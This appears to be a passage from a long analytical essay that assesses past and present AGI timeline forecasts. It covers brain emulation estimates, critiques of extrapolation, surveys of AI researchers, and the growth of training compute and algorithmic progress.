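As chip speeds stalled, enthusiasts were still answering the objection that exponential growth must end. In *14 objections against AI/Friendly AI/The Singularity answered*, Sotala (2007) replied that most versions of the argument require only minds smarter than human ones, a finite target. In January 2008, McCabe repeated much of Sotala's wording and added that engineers expected transistor counts to keep growing for at least another decade.

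They were right about infinity, and McCabe's ten-year forecast held up too. Brooks records commercial chips with features of 22 nanometres in 2012, 14 in 2014 and 10 in 2017, though each step took slightly more than two years. But ten years at two years per doubling is only a 32-fold gain. Whether that is enough depends on the starting point, and Sotala said only that "by some estimates" the top supercomputers already matched the brain. If so, the hardware was already sufficient, and the remaining problem was how to get the software. Sotala and McCabe suggested scanning brains or simulating evolution, and McCabe also proposed making the researchers smarter.

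Simulated evolution would let programmers create a mind without understanding one, because they could breed programs and keep the best. The difficulty is the amount of computation. A thousand generations of a million candidates, each run for a year before being judged, would take a billion brain-years. At 10^15 operations per second for one brain, Roadrunner, the fastest supercomputer of 2008, would have needed about 590 million years. If computer speed doubled every year for fifteen years, this would fall to about 18,000 years. These figures are only an illustration, and engineers could begin with simpler minds that live for minutes, but a decade of Moore's law was plainly not enough to evolve human-level minds directly.

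The more general idea, that people can produce a capable system without understanding how it thinks, has held up much better. Modern developers do this with backpropagation, which calculates how to adjust each connection in a single network. This takes far less computation than breeding millions of networks and discarding most of them.

McCabe's idea of making researchers smarter by improving their working memory is the weakest step in the argument. A correlation between working memory and IQ does not show that raising one would raise the other, and even a good explanation of the difference would not provide a safe way to change an adult brain. McCabe wrote only that it "might become possible", and gave no rate of progress for estimating a date.

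### Copying a brain

That left brain scanning, which Sandberg and Bostrom examined in far more detail after a workshop in Oxford in May 2007. Their plan, which they called whole brain emulation, was to slice up a preserved brain, scan it finely enough to trace its connections, and build a software model that behaves like the original. An emulation reproduces the internal causes of behaviour, whereas a simulation may reproduce only the results. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) illustrates the difference with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model could imitate the writer's style, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary left out, it would probably invent one. An emulation of the writer would have the memory or report that it did not.

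Whole brain emulation attracted forecasters because it seemed to turn a scientific mystery into an engineering project. Its builders would need to know how each part of the brain responds to its neighbours, but not why the whole is intelligent. Sandberg and Bostrom admitted that emulation is infeasible unless there is some scale below which the details stop mattering. Computers have such a scale, so a programmer can ignore the individual electrons.

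They listed eleven possible levels of detail, from broad functional modules down to quantum states. In an informal poll, most workshop participants expected to need something between level 4 and level 6. For each level, Sandberg and Bostrom estimated the computing required to run one human brain in real time and the earliest year in which $1 million would buy it:

| Level | What the model tracks | Operations per second | Memory (terabytes) | Year, fast trend | Year, slow trend |
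|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Average activity of groups of neurons | 10^15 | 50 | 2008 | 2023 |
| 4 | Individual neurons and their pulses | 10^18 | 8,000 | 2019 | 2042 |
| 5 | Also currents and voltages within each neuron | 10^22 | 10,000 | 2033 | 2068 |
| 6 | Also the chemicals that cells use | 10^25 | 1,000,000 | 2044 | 2087 |
| 10 | Every molecule | 10^43 | 3 × 10^14 | 2111 | 2201 |

The years are for processing power, which is harder to get than memory. Computing per dollar would rise tenfold every 3.7 years on the fast trend, as it had for supercomputers, and every 6.4 years on the slow trend, as it had for ordinary computers. A project with $1 billion could start about eleven years earlier on the fast trend or nineteen on the slow one. Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that if level 5 is enough, human emulation should be possible before mid-century.

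A twenty-year forecast made in 2008 therefore depended heavily on the level. With $1 billion, level 4 would be achievable by 2023 even on the slow trend. Level 5 would arrive in 2022 on the fast trend or 2049 on the slow one, and level 6 would not arrive within the twenty years on either.

The slow trend was more accurate for supercomputers. It implies that $1 billion would buy 4 × 10^17 operations per second in about 2020, almost exactly what Japan got with Fugaku. AI chips were cheaper. At the price Carlsmith gave for a V100 in 2020, $1 million bought up to 10^16 operations per second, about nine years ahead of the slow trend and eight behind the fast one. So the hardware forecasts were reasonable, and hardware is no longer the main obstacle to emulation.

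### Big simulations and small maps

Sotala and McCabe cited two projects as signs that brain simulation was well under way. One team had run a second's worth of a model "as complex as half a mouse brain", and the Blue Brain project, which used an IBM supercomputer, aimed to simulate a whole human brain.

Sandberg and Bostrom's survey shows how little of a brain either project had reproduced. The half-mouse model had 8 million simple neurons with 6,300 connections each, and ran at a tenth of natural speed. Blue Brain was modelling a single column of cortex in much finer detail, but the column had only about 10,000 neurons, one ten-millionth of the human total. Large models of the time did not copy any particular animal's wiring, and their builders drew the variations between neurons from random distributions. In 2005 Eugene Izhikevich ran a model with as many neurons as a human brain on 27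 processors, but each simulated second took fifty days, and the program generated connections whenever it needed them because it could not store them. Matching the brain's number of neurons is therefore weak evidence of progress toward a mind.

Wiring maps are better evidence, and researchers have made real progress with them. This is how far the work had come by late 2025, according to Zanichelli and colleagues:

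| Animal | Wiring | Recorded activity | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm *C. elegans* | About ten complete maps | About half of all neurons at once | Basic behaviours in a simulated body |
| Fruit fly | Complete adult maps, male and female | Tens of thousands of neurons | Whole-brain models that predict responses in feeding and grooming |
| Zebrafish larva | Whole brain scanned, corrections under way | About 80% of the brain | Particular circuits, such as eye control |
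| Mouse | One cubic millimetre of cortex, 0.2% of the brain | About a million neurons, 1% of the brain | Patches of cortex with inferred wiring |
| Human | About one cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the brain | Tiny areas, in hospital patients | Human-sized test runs with simplified biology |

The human sample contains about 16,000 identified cells, and researchers had fully checked the tracing of only 104 neurons.

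The cost of mapping one neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the first worm map, published in 1986, to about $100 in recent zebrafish projects. At that price, mapping the roughly 100 billion neurons of a human brain would still cost $10 trillion. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), a summary of the same research, projects that the cost per neuron will fall toward $1 by 2030, which would bring a human map to about $100 billion.

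Recording a living brain is harder than imaging a dead one, which can stay on the microscope for years. Researchers must record the living brain while it works, without overheating or poisoning it. The rate at which instruments can collect data from neurons has risen about a hundredfold since 2008, doubling every two and a half years. Even at that pace, going from 1% of a mouse brain to all of it would take until the 2040s, and Zanichelli and colleagues expect physical limits to make whole-brain recording in mammals extremely difficult for the foreseeable future.

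Sandberg and Bostrom had expected the most likely bottlenecks to be computing power and money for scanning facilities. Zanichelli and colleagues now think the main problem is a lack of data for the models. They estimate that a simple model of a mouse brain needs about 10^14 operations per second, which a single current AI chip can provide, though the model's one or two terabytes of memory would take several chips. Nobody has the measurements to fill in that model. The usual scans show where neurons connect but reveal little about the strength of each connection or the chemicals involved. Cheaper computers alone will not speed up brain emulation considerably, but more money and staff might, since fewer than 500 people worldwide work on it directly.

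### Nordmann on extrapolation

In *Singular Simplicity* (June 2008), the philosopher Alfred Nordmann criticized the habit of extending growth curves to biology. He used the example of devices that let people send signals from the brain to a computer. Users could send 2 bits a minute in 2002 and 40 in 2006, and enthusiasts reasoned that at this rate the devices would be as fast as speech by 2020.

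Two measurements are too few to show what curve the rate was following. If it had kept growing twentyfold every four years, users would have been sending 1.4 million bits a minute by 2020, or about 180,000 letters at Nordmann's eight bits per letter, which is far faster than anyone talks. If it had grown by the same number of bits each year, they would have been sending about 22 letters a minute.

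Nordmann also named a specific obstacle, the intense concentration that users needed to send each bit. He thought that researchers would have to learn much more about how particular thoughts relate to events in the brain to remove it. Later implants partly avoided this problem by decoding the movements that a paralysed person attempts when trying to speak, which does not require a theory of thought. Nordmann's warning about the curve was sound, but this obstacle was easier to get around than he suggested.

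Yet the trend that Moore drew from four data points lasted for about fifty years, so the number of points cannot fully explain why some extrapolations fail. Engineers knew how to keep shrinking components, and Nordmann notes that the chip industry adopted Moore's law as its road map and spent vast sums to keep up with it. Brain interfaces had neither advantage in 2006. Nordmann's criticism is weaker against the forecasts for computers. He accused enthusiasts of extending Moore's law indefinitely, but Bostrom had extended it by only fifteen years.

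### The complexity brake

Paul Allen, the co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves attacked the software forecasts more directly in October 2011. According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near*, they argued that human-level AI needs software as well as hardware, and that there are three ways to get the software: understand the brain in detail, duplicate one, or build something equivalent from scratch. They thought that none was likely to succeed by 2045, Kurzweil's date for the singularity.

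Their main reason was what they called the "complexity brake". In a passage that the economist Arnold Kling quotes in *The Complexity Brake*, they argue that the more deeply scientists study a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need and the more complicated their theories become. Each new discovery about the brain takes more effort than the last. Faster computers would not necessarily help, because progress is limited by what people can work out. Allen and Greaves added that a brain is unlike a chip with billions of identical transistors, because evolution has shaped each brain structure for a particular job.

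They also doubted that a scan could substitute for understanding. In an analogy that Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* reports, they compared relying on a scan to simulating a bird's flight from a complete diagram of its anatomy, which would not show how the parts work together in the air. Cannon (2011) disagreed in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, arguing that scanning lets people model systems they do not understand.

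The worm is the best test of this disagreement so far. It has only 302 neurons, and biologists have had its wiring diagram since 1986. In 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom saw no obstacle to attempting an invertebrate emulation immediately. Seventeen years later, researchers could reproduce some basic behaviours but still lacked a complete emulation, largely because the diagram does not show how each neuron behaves. That favours Allen and Greaves, although better recordings might still let modellers fit the missing details without a theory of the worm's cognition. Allen also helped to pay for brain mapping. *How far are we from a human brain simulation*, from the Allen Institute, which he founded, describes the institute's leading role in mapping the cubic millimetre of mouse cortex.

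Kurzweil (2011) replied within days in *Kurzweil responds*, complaining that Allen had cited only an essay from 2001 and appeared not to have read the book he was criticising. His main counterargument was that the genome compresses to about 50 million bytes, far too little to specify every structure in the brain separately, so the brain must use a limited number of designs many times over.

The arithmetic is right, though a short recipe can still be hard to understand, especially when living cells have to carry it out. The arithmetic also supports one of the three ways to get the software much more strongly than the other two. Sandberg and Bostrom's level 4 model of an adult brain takes 8,000 terabytes, about 160 million times as much information as Kurzweil's compressed genome. Most of the difference must come from growth and learning. Copying an adult brain requires measuring all of that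 information, whereas a learning machine can start with a short program and learn the rest from data.

Developers took the second approach, and it led to the AI systems of 2026. Allen and Greaves correctly expected neuroscience to be slow, but they overestimated how much this would hold back AI because they underestimated how far engineers could get by building from scratch. Kurzweil was closer to right about the power of general learning, but he had expected to find the design in brain scans.

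He also disputed the idea that software improves slowly, citing a benchmark planning problem that computers solved 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988. Faster processors accounted for a factor of about 1,000, and better algorithms for the remaining 43,000. This was good evidence that algorithms can improve as fast as hardware once people know how to state a problem, but in 2011 nobody could state general intelligence that way.

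## 2012 onward: how past forecasts did and what surveyed researchers expect

*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) examined a database of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, which two researchers at the Singularity Institute had collected from the literature. Ninety-five of them gave a date for a machine with roughly human abilities.

The predictions came in many forms, so Armstrong reduced each one to a single year. He used the midpoint of a range, the year given a 50% chance in a probability forecast, and the median answer from a group of experts. If a prediction gave a year only for a lesser AI or only for a superintelligent one, he used that year unchanged, since the list contained about as many of each. Phrases like "within thirty years" took some judgement because they could mean a range or a deadline.

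The predicted dates often differed by fifty years. But 34 of the 95 predictions put AI 16 to 25 years away at the time of writing, whereas an even spread over 75 years would put only about 13 in any ten-year range. The 15 predictions that had already failed by 2012 showed much the same pattern.

The comparison with failed predictions is weaker than it looks, because a prediction could fail by 2012 only if its date had passed. A 1970 prediction that AI would take sixty years could not be on the list, even if that prediction turns out to be wrong, so the list was bound to contain mostly predictions of short and medium waits.

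### Why "twenty years away" is a warning

Armstrong and Sotala describe a common explanation for the pattern. Twenty years is close enough to make a researcher's present work seem important, but too far away for anyone to prove the researcher wrong within their current career. Whatever the cause, if people predict the same wait in every decade, most of them must be wrong, and another such prediction is weak evidence of when AI will arrive. The fifteen-to-twenty-year claim falls in this range, so it needs better support than its proponent's confidence.

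But the pattern is evidence about forecasters and cannot rule out that AI is twenty years away. If AGI ever arrives, the people who predicted twenty years earlier that it was twenty years away will have been right, though their reasoning may have been as poor as that of earlier forecasters.

Tracking how a forecast changes over time is more useful. A date calculated from a doubling time and a threshold should stay roughly the same, so the wait should shrink by about a year every year. Kurzweil has kept to 2029 since 1999, so his wait has fallen from thirty years to about three. Someone who said "twenty years" in 1999 and still says it has either abandoned the original calculation or never made one.

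Armstrong and Sotala also objected to the reasoning behind many of the dates. They distinguished "grind", which takes a fairly predictable amount of work and money, from insight, which is much harder to predict. Moore's law is an extreme case of grind, because the efforts of many engineers average out to a smooth curve. Mathematicians, they noted, seldom tried to predict when someone would prove the Riemann hypothesis, which was posed in 1859 and then still unsolved. Forecasters can use Moore's law to set a date for AI only if AI needs no new insight, and they often didn't argue that this was so.

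### Do forecasters expect to be saved just in time?

Another theory is that forecasters pick dates that let them live to see AI. In 1993 the computer scientist Pattie Maes listed colleagues at MIT who had publicly predicted that people would be able to copy their minds into computers. She found that each had predicted it would happen around the time they turned seventy. Kevin Kelly, an editor of *Wired* magazine, later named the pattern the Maes–Garreau law, after Maes and the writer Joel Garreau.

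Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 of the predictions. Only 12 of these, or 22%, put AI within five years before or after the forecaster's expected death. The strict version of the law, in which predicted dates cluster at the very end of the forecaster's life, therefore failed the test. A looser version, in which forecasters tend to expect AI within their lifetimes, is harder to test because any forty-year-old who predicts AI in twenty years fits it.

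### The misread column

Armstrong and Sotala reported that experts and non-experts made almost identical predictions. Of the 62 experts, 21 (34%) predicted that AI would arrive in 16 to 25 years, as did 13 of the 33 non-experts (39%). *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) repeated the finding.

It came from a spreadsheet error. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the public data had no column recording who was an expert. One column recorded how each person had reached their prediction, and exactly 62 predictions had the entry "expert authority". That label apparently covered experts who relied on intuition and non-experts who relied on experts, so an AI researcher who gave an argument was counted as a "non-expert". Good, Moravec and Kurzweil each appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala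 agreed that they had made a mistake.

Armstrong then sorted an edited version of the data by the forecaster's field:

| Forecasters | AI in 10 to 25 years | AI in 75 years or more |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The groups differed widely, though Armstrong called the data "incredibly sparse". AGI researchers were the most optimistic, perhaps because people who expect AGI soon are more likely to work on it. They may still be right, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had started with different views.

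After the correction, forecasters still disagree widely, and the Maes–Garreau law still fails. Forecasters also still favor dates about two decades away, but less strongly. Armstrong's new table has 36% of predictions in a fifteen-year band, while the original had the same share in a ten-year band.

The 2014 paper also contains case studies that do not depend on the misread column. The proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which launched AI as a field, would have seemed the most reliable forecast of its time but was wildly inaccurate. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, an outsider who attacked the field, was far more prescient. Volunteers who checked Kurzweil's 1999 predictions found them surprisingly good, although his own assessment of them was very inaccurate. Armstrong and colleagues concluded that predictions based on a model are better than those based on judgement alone. That favours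 forecasts like Bostrom's, whose reasoning readers can examine, over a date that an eminent person gives without explanation.

### Asking researchers directly

Published predictions are biased toward people who expect AI soon, because someone who thinks it is a century away has little reason to write about it. A survey can reduce this bias by asking everyone in a group.

Forecasts in early surveys varied, and many were much longer than twenty years. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) describes a 1972 poll of 67 British and American computer scientists. The most common forecast for human-level computing was more than fifty years, while nearly as many people chose twenty years as chose fifty. At a 2006 conference, 41% of 123 people thought machines would need more than fifty years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41% said they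 never would.

Müller and Bostrom invited 549 people to take a survey in 2012 and 2013, and 170 replied. They asked about "high-level machine intelligence" rather than "AGI", and defined it as the ability to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Respondents gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of it, assuming science continued without major disruption. The median answers were 2022, 2040 and 2075.

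The overall median depends heavily on who replied. Of the 170 respondents, 72 had attended conferences on AGI in Oxford, and their median was 2040. The 29 who replied from a list of the hundred most-cited AI authors had a median of 2050, as did 26 members of a Greek AI association. The overall median also excludes seven people who answered "never". Even the enthusiasts at the AGI conferences expected to wait 27 or 28 years for an even chance, well beyond the fifteen-to-twenty-year window.

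Müller and Bostrom also asked which lines of research would contribute most. Cognitive science was the most common choice, at 48% of respondents. Fewer than 40% chose each of artificial neural networks, faster hardware and large datasets, though today's leading AI systems depend on all three. In the AGI group, 46% chose brain emulation, but none of the most-cited authors did. Respondents' choices had no relevant correlation with the dates they forecast, which suggests that few of them based their dates on a definite plan for building the machine.

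### All tasks and all jobs

Grace has led the largest series of surveys since then. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, compares the results from 2016, 2022 and 2023. Grace's team recruited researchers who had recently published at leading AI venues. In 2022, 738 took part, and in 2023, 2,778 did.

One question asked when unaided machines would be able to do "every task better and more cheaply than human workers". This is a much higher standard than Müller and Bostrom's "most human professions". Another asked when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply. Both concerned what would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it. The table gives the year in which the combined forecast reached 50%, with the first two sample sizes from *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025):

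| Survey | Answers about tasks | All tasks | All jobs | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 259 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 461 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 1,714 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

The gap makes little sense if respondents took the questions literally. A job is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every job, or very nearly. Grace and colleagues do not know what causes it. One possibility is that researchers had more obstacles in mind when they reached the jobs question, because they had just estimated when truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, and then thought of an occupation likely to be among the last to be automated.

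The 2023 answers conflict in another way. According to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, respondents gave a 25% chance that machines could do all tasks by the early 2030s, but a median chance of 5% that AI could do an AI researcher's job by 2033.

Answers also depended on how the question was asked. Half of the respondents named the year by which they thought the event would reach a given probability, and the other half gave a probability for a given year. In 2023 the first group's answers implied an even chance that AI could do all tasks within 17 years, which fits the fifteen-to-twenty-year claim. The second group's answers implied an even chance within 34 years.

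Grace and colleagues tried a third method, closer to the growth argument. They asked researchers what fraction of the distance to human-level performance their own area had covered since they joined it, then extrapolated from that rate. The median projection reached human level in 19 years. This method assumes that researchers can judge how much distance remains, and Bostrom had the same difficulty with the brain.

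Grace and colleagues combined the answers into one date by fitting a smooth curve to each respondent's three pairs of years and probabilities, then averaging the curves. Both steps require judgement, as Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*

### Thirteen years in one

Between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, the forecast date for all tasks moved 13 years earlier, and the forecast date for all jobs moved 48 years earlier. Over the previous six years, the date for all tasks had moved one year earlier, while the date for all jobs had moved 28 years later.

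The thirteen-year shift probably happened because many researchers changed their minds, not because of an accident of sampling. It was statistically significant among the people who named years, and although the 2023 survey added four publication venues, researchers from those venues held similar opinions to the rest. OpenAI launched ChatGPT between the two surveys. Forecasters should change their minds when they see strong new evidence, so the shift alone does not show that they were unreasonable.

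Researchers had become much more optimistic about when machines could do everything, but their forecasts for specific abilities barely moved. Over the 32 tasks that appeared in both surveys, such as folding laundry or writing a hit song, the average date moved only one year earlier. Of 18 tasks that Grace had also included in 2016, 15 now had later dates than in that survey.

Forecasts can also move later. *Forecasting AI Progress* reports that when researchers in 2019 resurveyed participants from 2016, the participants' combined date had moved from 2062 to 2076.

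With swings this large in both directions, a survey date could easily be wrong by a decade or two, which is as long as the claim's fifteen-to-twenty-year window. The surveys are better evidence that informed people disagree, and that many consider AGI within a few decades a serious possibility.

Forecasters outside the field have changed their estimates even more. *Futures with Digital Minds* cites the forecasting site Metaculus, where the median forecast for the first general AI moved from 2055 in January 2022 to 2033 in June 2025.

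Surveys may also overrepresent researchers who are optimistic about their field, as *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns. Grace and colleagues checked for this in 2023 and found that most groups responded at similar rates, so it is a smaller concern than the wording of the questions.

### The surveys of 2024 to 2026

In March 2025, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published a survey of 475 researchers. Voss (2026), in *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034*, reports that 76% thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI. This bears on the claim's second premise, that enough of some growing quantity is sufficient. A researcher who doubts current approaches may still expect someone to find a better one within twenty years, so the result is not a forecast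 that AGI is far away. What counts as "current approaches" also changes as developers change how they train and use their models.

According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace ran another survey in 2024, and one of its forecasts already appears to have been far too late. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that over 1,000 researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a major open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, which each carry a million-dollar prize. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, less than two years after the survey and about 28 years before the median date, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

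Experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's standing panel were less pessimistic about mathematics. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) asked 339 experts for the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. The median answer was 60%, but a quarter of the experts said 81% or more and another quarter said 30% or less.

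These errors show that researchers can badly underestimate AI on a hard intellectual problem. The "all tasks" date is not necessarily wrong by the same amount, because those tasks include physical work such as wiring a house, which depends on robots as well as reasoning.

The newest panel forecast for AGI, Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), reports answers from April and May 2026. To count as AGI, a commercial system must outperform 90% of human professionals on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and cost no more than five times as much as a person. The median expert gave an 80% chance of this happening before 2100. If it happens by then, the experts' median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. Superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting world events, gave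 a median of 2047.

The 2050 date does not account for the 20% chance that AGI does not arrive this century. Multiplying the median answers gives a rough overall chance of 20% by 2039 and 40% by 2050. A window of fifteen to twenty years from 2026 ends between 2041 and 2046, so the typical expert on the panel thought the claim was probably false but still plausible.

Even that reading needs care, because the experts were predicting when most of the panel would agree that AGI exists, and a stubborn panel could take years to agree. The Forecasting Research Institute had already revised *Introducing LEAP*, its announcement of the panel, after readers objected that it had reported forecasts of this kind as plain probabilities. The experts also answered before the mathematical results of September, and Todd found that the panel's shorter-range forecasts had mostly underestimated the speed of progress.

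Researchers' forecasts also depend on whether society lets the work continue. Müller and Bostrom told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption, as did Grace and colleagues in their question about tasks. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported on a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI. If governments or companies slowed or stopped it, AGI could arrive later than the surveyed researchers predicted, even if they judged the technology correctly.

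## 2012 onward: computing for AI grows faster than Moore's law

In 2012 researchers at the University of Toronto trained a neural network called AlexNet to recognise images, and it won the field's best-known contest by a wide margin. They trained it for five or six days on two graphics cards made for video games. Training a neural network mostly means multiplying large tables of numbers, which graphics processors (GPUs) do well, so the stall in chip speeds after 2004 did little to slow training.

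Researchers could also buy more GPUs instead of waiting for better chips, provided their engineers could divide the training among them. According to OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), most large training runs used one to eight GPUs until 2014. From 2014 to 2016 they used 10 to 100, but each extra GPU helped less than the last. New training methods and faster connections between chips then considerably increased the number of GPUs a training run could use effectively.

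Chip designers also improved performance in ways other than shrinking transistors. Epoch AI, a research institute that measures trends in AI, found that Nvidia's GB300 chip, which went on sale in 2025, delivers about 200 times the performance of the company's P100 from 2016. By Nvidia's count, the GB300 has less than 14 times as many transistors (208 billion against 15.3 billion), spread across two large pieces of silicon. Most of the remaining fifteenfold gain came from circuits designed for the arithmetic of neural networks.

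### A doubling every 3.4 months

OpenAI's analysis made the break with Moore's law widely known. From 1959 to 2012, the computing used to train notable AI systems doubled about every two years. OpenAI found that after 2012, the computing used in the largest training runs doubled every 3.4 months. By the end of 2017 it had grown more than 300,000-fold, while doubling every two years would have increased it only sevenfold.

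OpenAI thought the trend could continue for several more years, though it expected cost to end it eventually. Two months later, Carey (2018) replied in *Interpreting AI compute trends* that experiments growing at that rate would quickly become unaffordable.

Carey was right. AlphaGo Zero, the Go-playing program that was the last point on OpenAI's graph, took about 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP to train. If the record had kept doubling every 3.4 months, it would have reached about 2.6 × 10^31 FLOP by July 2025. The largest known training run at that date, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, according to Epoch AI. After less than eight years, the extrapolation was too high by a factor of about 50,000.

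AlphaGo Zero was also an odd place to end a trend line, since most of its computing went into practice games against itself. When Epoch AI measured the trend again in 2024 with far more data, it found that training compute for notable models had grown 4.1-fold a year since 2010, doubling about every six months. Training compute for the ten largest models at any time grew faster than that until about 2018, then slowed to roughly the same pace. One plausible explanation is that early experiments were small compared with the hardware already available, so researchers could expand them quickly until they needed to build special clusters of chips.

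The slower rate has proved much more accurate. If training compute had grown fourfold a year from GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, the largest model would have used 10^25 FLOP by March 2023. GPT-4 came out that month, and Epoch AI estimates that its training used 2 × 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI's latest estimate, in *Trends in AI*, is that training compute for leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. This is still almost five times as fast as Moore's law.

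### Multiplying the factors

The computing in a training run is the product of three quantities:

**training compute = number of chips × operations per second on each × seconds of training**

Epoch AI estimated that since 2018 the number of chips used in a training run has grown 1.69-fold a year, the speed of each chip 1.41-fold, and the length of the run 1.53-fold. These multiply to about 3.6, somewhat below the 4.2 that Epoch AI measured directly, because developers do not publish all three figures for every model. Only chip speed is related to Moore's law, and it accounts for little more than a quarter of the growth.

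The growth in training compute can also be divided into a 3.5-fold annual rise in the cost of training and a 1.49-fold annual rise in the performance that a dollar of chips buys, according to Epoch AI's current figures. An earlier study, *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024), put the growth in cost at 2.4-fold a year since 2016, so spending growth appears to have sped up. Longer training runs explain part of the rising cost, since developers pay for the chips for more months. Epoch AI found that the length of leading runs has grown 1.4-fold a year since 2020, which leaves a 2.5-fold annual rise in spending on the chips themselves.

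Effective compute also includes algorithmic progress. If better methods let a developer reach the same result with a third of the computing, each FLOP is worth three of the old ones. With annual estimates of threefold and tenfold for algorithmic progress, the whole calculation is:

| Factor | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Spending on the chips in use | 2.5 times |
| Length of the training run | 1.4 times |
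| Chip performance per dollar | 1.49 times |
| **Training compute (product of the above)** | **5.2 times** |
| Algorithmic progress | 3 to 10 times |
| **Effective compute** | **16 to 52 times** |

Multiplying the growth factors for training compute gives a figure close to the measured fivefold annual increase. Higher spending and longer runs contribute about 1.8 doublings a year, and better chips contribute 0.6.

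The figure for chips comes from only three years of sales, and Epoch AI gives a range of 36% to 66% a year. Performance per dollar barely changed until mid-2024, then roughly doubled when buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. But a comparison over nine years gives the same rate. The GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did, so its performance per dollar is about 37 times as high, which is a gain of 49% a year.

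Smaller number formats are a separate source of growth. A chip can do roughly twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, and neural networks tolerate the lost precision well. Epoch AI multiplies each chip's operations by the number of bits in them, so its 49% figure leaves out most of this gain. A plain count of operations includes the extra doubling, but developers can't repeat it many times. Four halvings reduce a 16-bit number to a single bit, and training would probably suffer well before the last one.

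### Better methods, or bigger runs?

Algorithmic progress is the most uncertain factor in the table. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates it by putting many models' test results on one scale. At a fixed amount of training compute, scores rose 0.297 units a year. Multiplying training compute by e (about 2.7) raised them 0.168 units. A year of better methods was therefore worth as much as multiplying compute by

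**e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6**

Other approaches give different answers. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) estimates about threefold a year, based on the falling price of a given level of performance. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses a range of twofold to sixfold. In February 2026, Epoch AI's newsletter gave a best guess of tenfold, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between twofold and fiftyfold. Compounded over fifteen years, the ends of that range differ by a factor of about 10^21, so long forecasts that depend on this number are unreliable.

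What these estimates measure is also uncertain. Previous research had credited better algorithms with a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to reproduce that gain by replacing the newer components of a small modern language model with older ones and measuring how much more computing it needed to reach the same accuracy. Together, the components they tested accounted for less than a tenfold gain.

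The big gains came from changes whose value grows with scale. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, replaced an older design called the LSTM. It needed about an eighth of the LSTM's computing to reach an easy target, and only a twenty-ninth to reach a harder one. When Gundlach's team extended these trends to the training runs of 2023, they could account for a 3,360-fold gain. Measured in doublings, 88% of that gain came from the move to transformers and a better balance between a model's size and the amount of data it learns from.

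If that is right, much of the apparent progress from new ideas came from a few old ones that worked better as training compute grew, and "algorithmic progress" would slow whenever growth in compute did. But the LSTM experiments used less than 10^17 FLOP, and the researchers extrapolated the results to 10^23, more than a million times as much. They also did not test improvements in training data, which may be the main source of recent progress. Epoch AI's newsletter noted that models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which is hard to explain if better methods only help larger runs.

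### Smaller transistors now bring little

Component density, the measure Moore himself used, no longer doubles every two years. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced AI chips, began mass production of its "2-nanometre" generation in late 2025. (The name is a marketing label, and no part of the transistor is that small.) TSMC advertised about 15% more density than the generation it had introduced two years earlier. It plans to release its next major generation, A14, in 2028, with a density gain of a little over 20%. At either rate, density takes about a decade to double.

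A 2022 roadmap from imec, a Belgian research centre that works with chip manufacturers, runs to 2036 and relies increasingly on stacking transistors. Stacking and joining several pieces of silicon can keep raising the number of transistors in one package, but the manufacturer has to pay for each extra layer or piece. Shrinking transistors used to provide more of them for nearly the same money.

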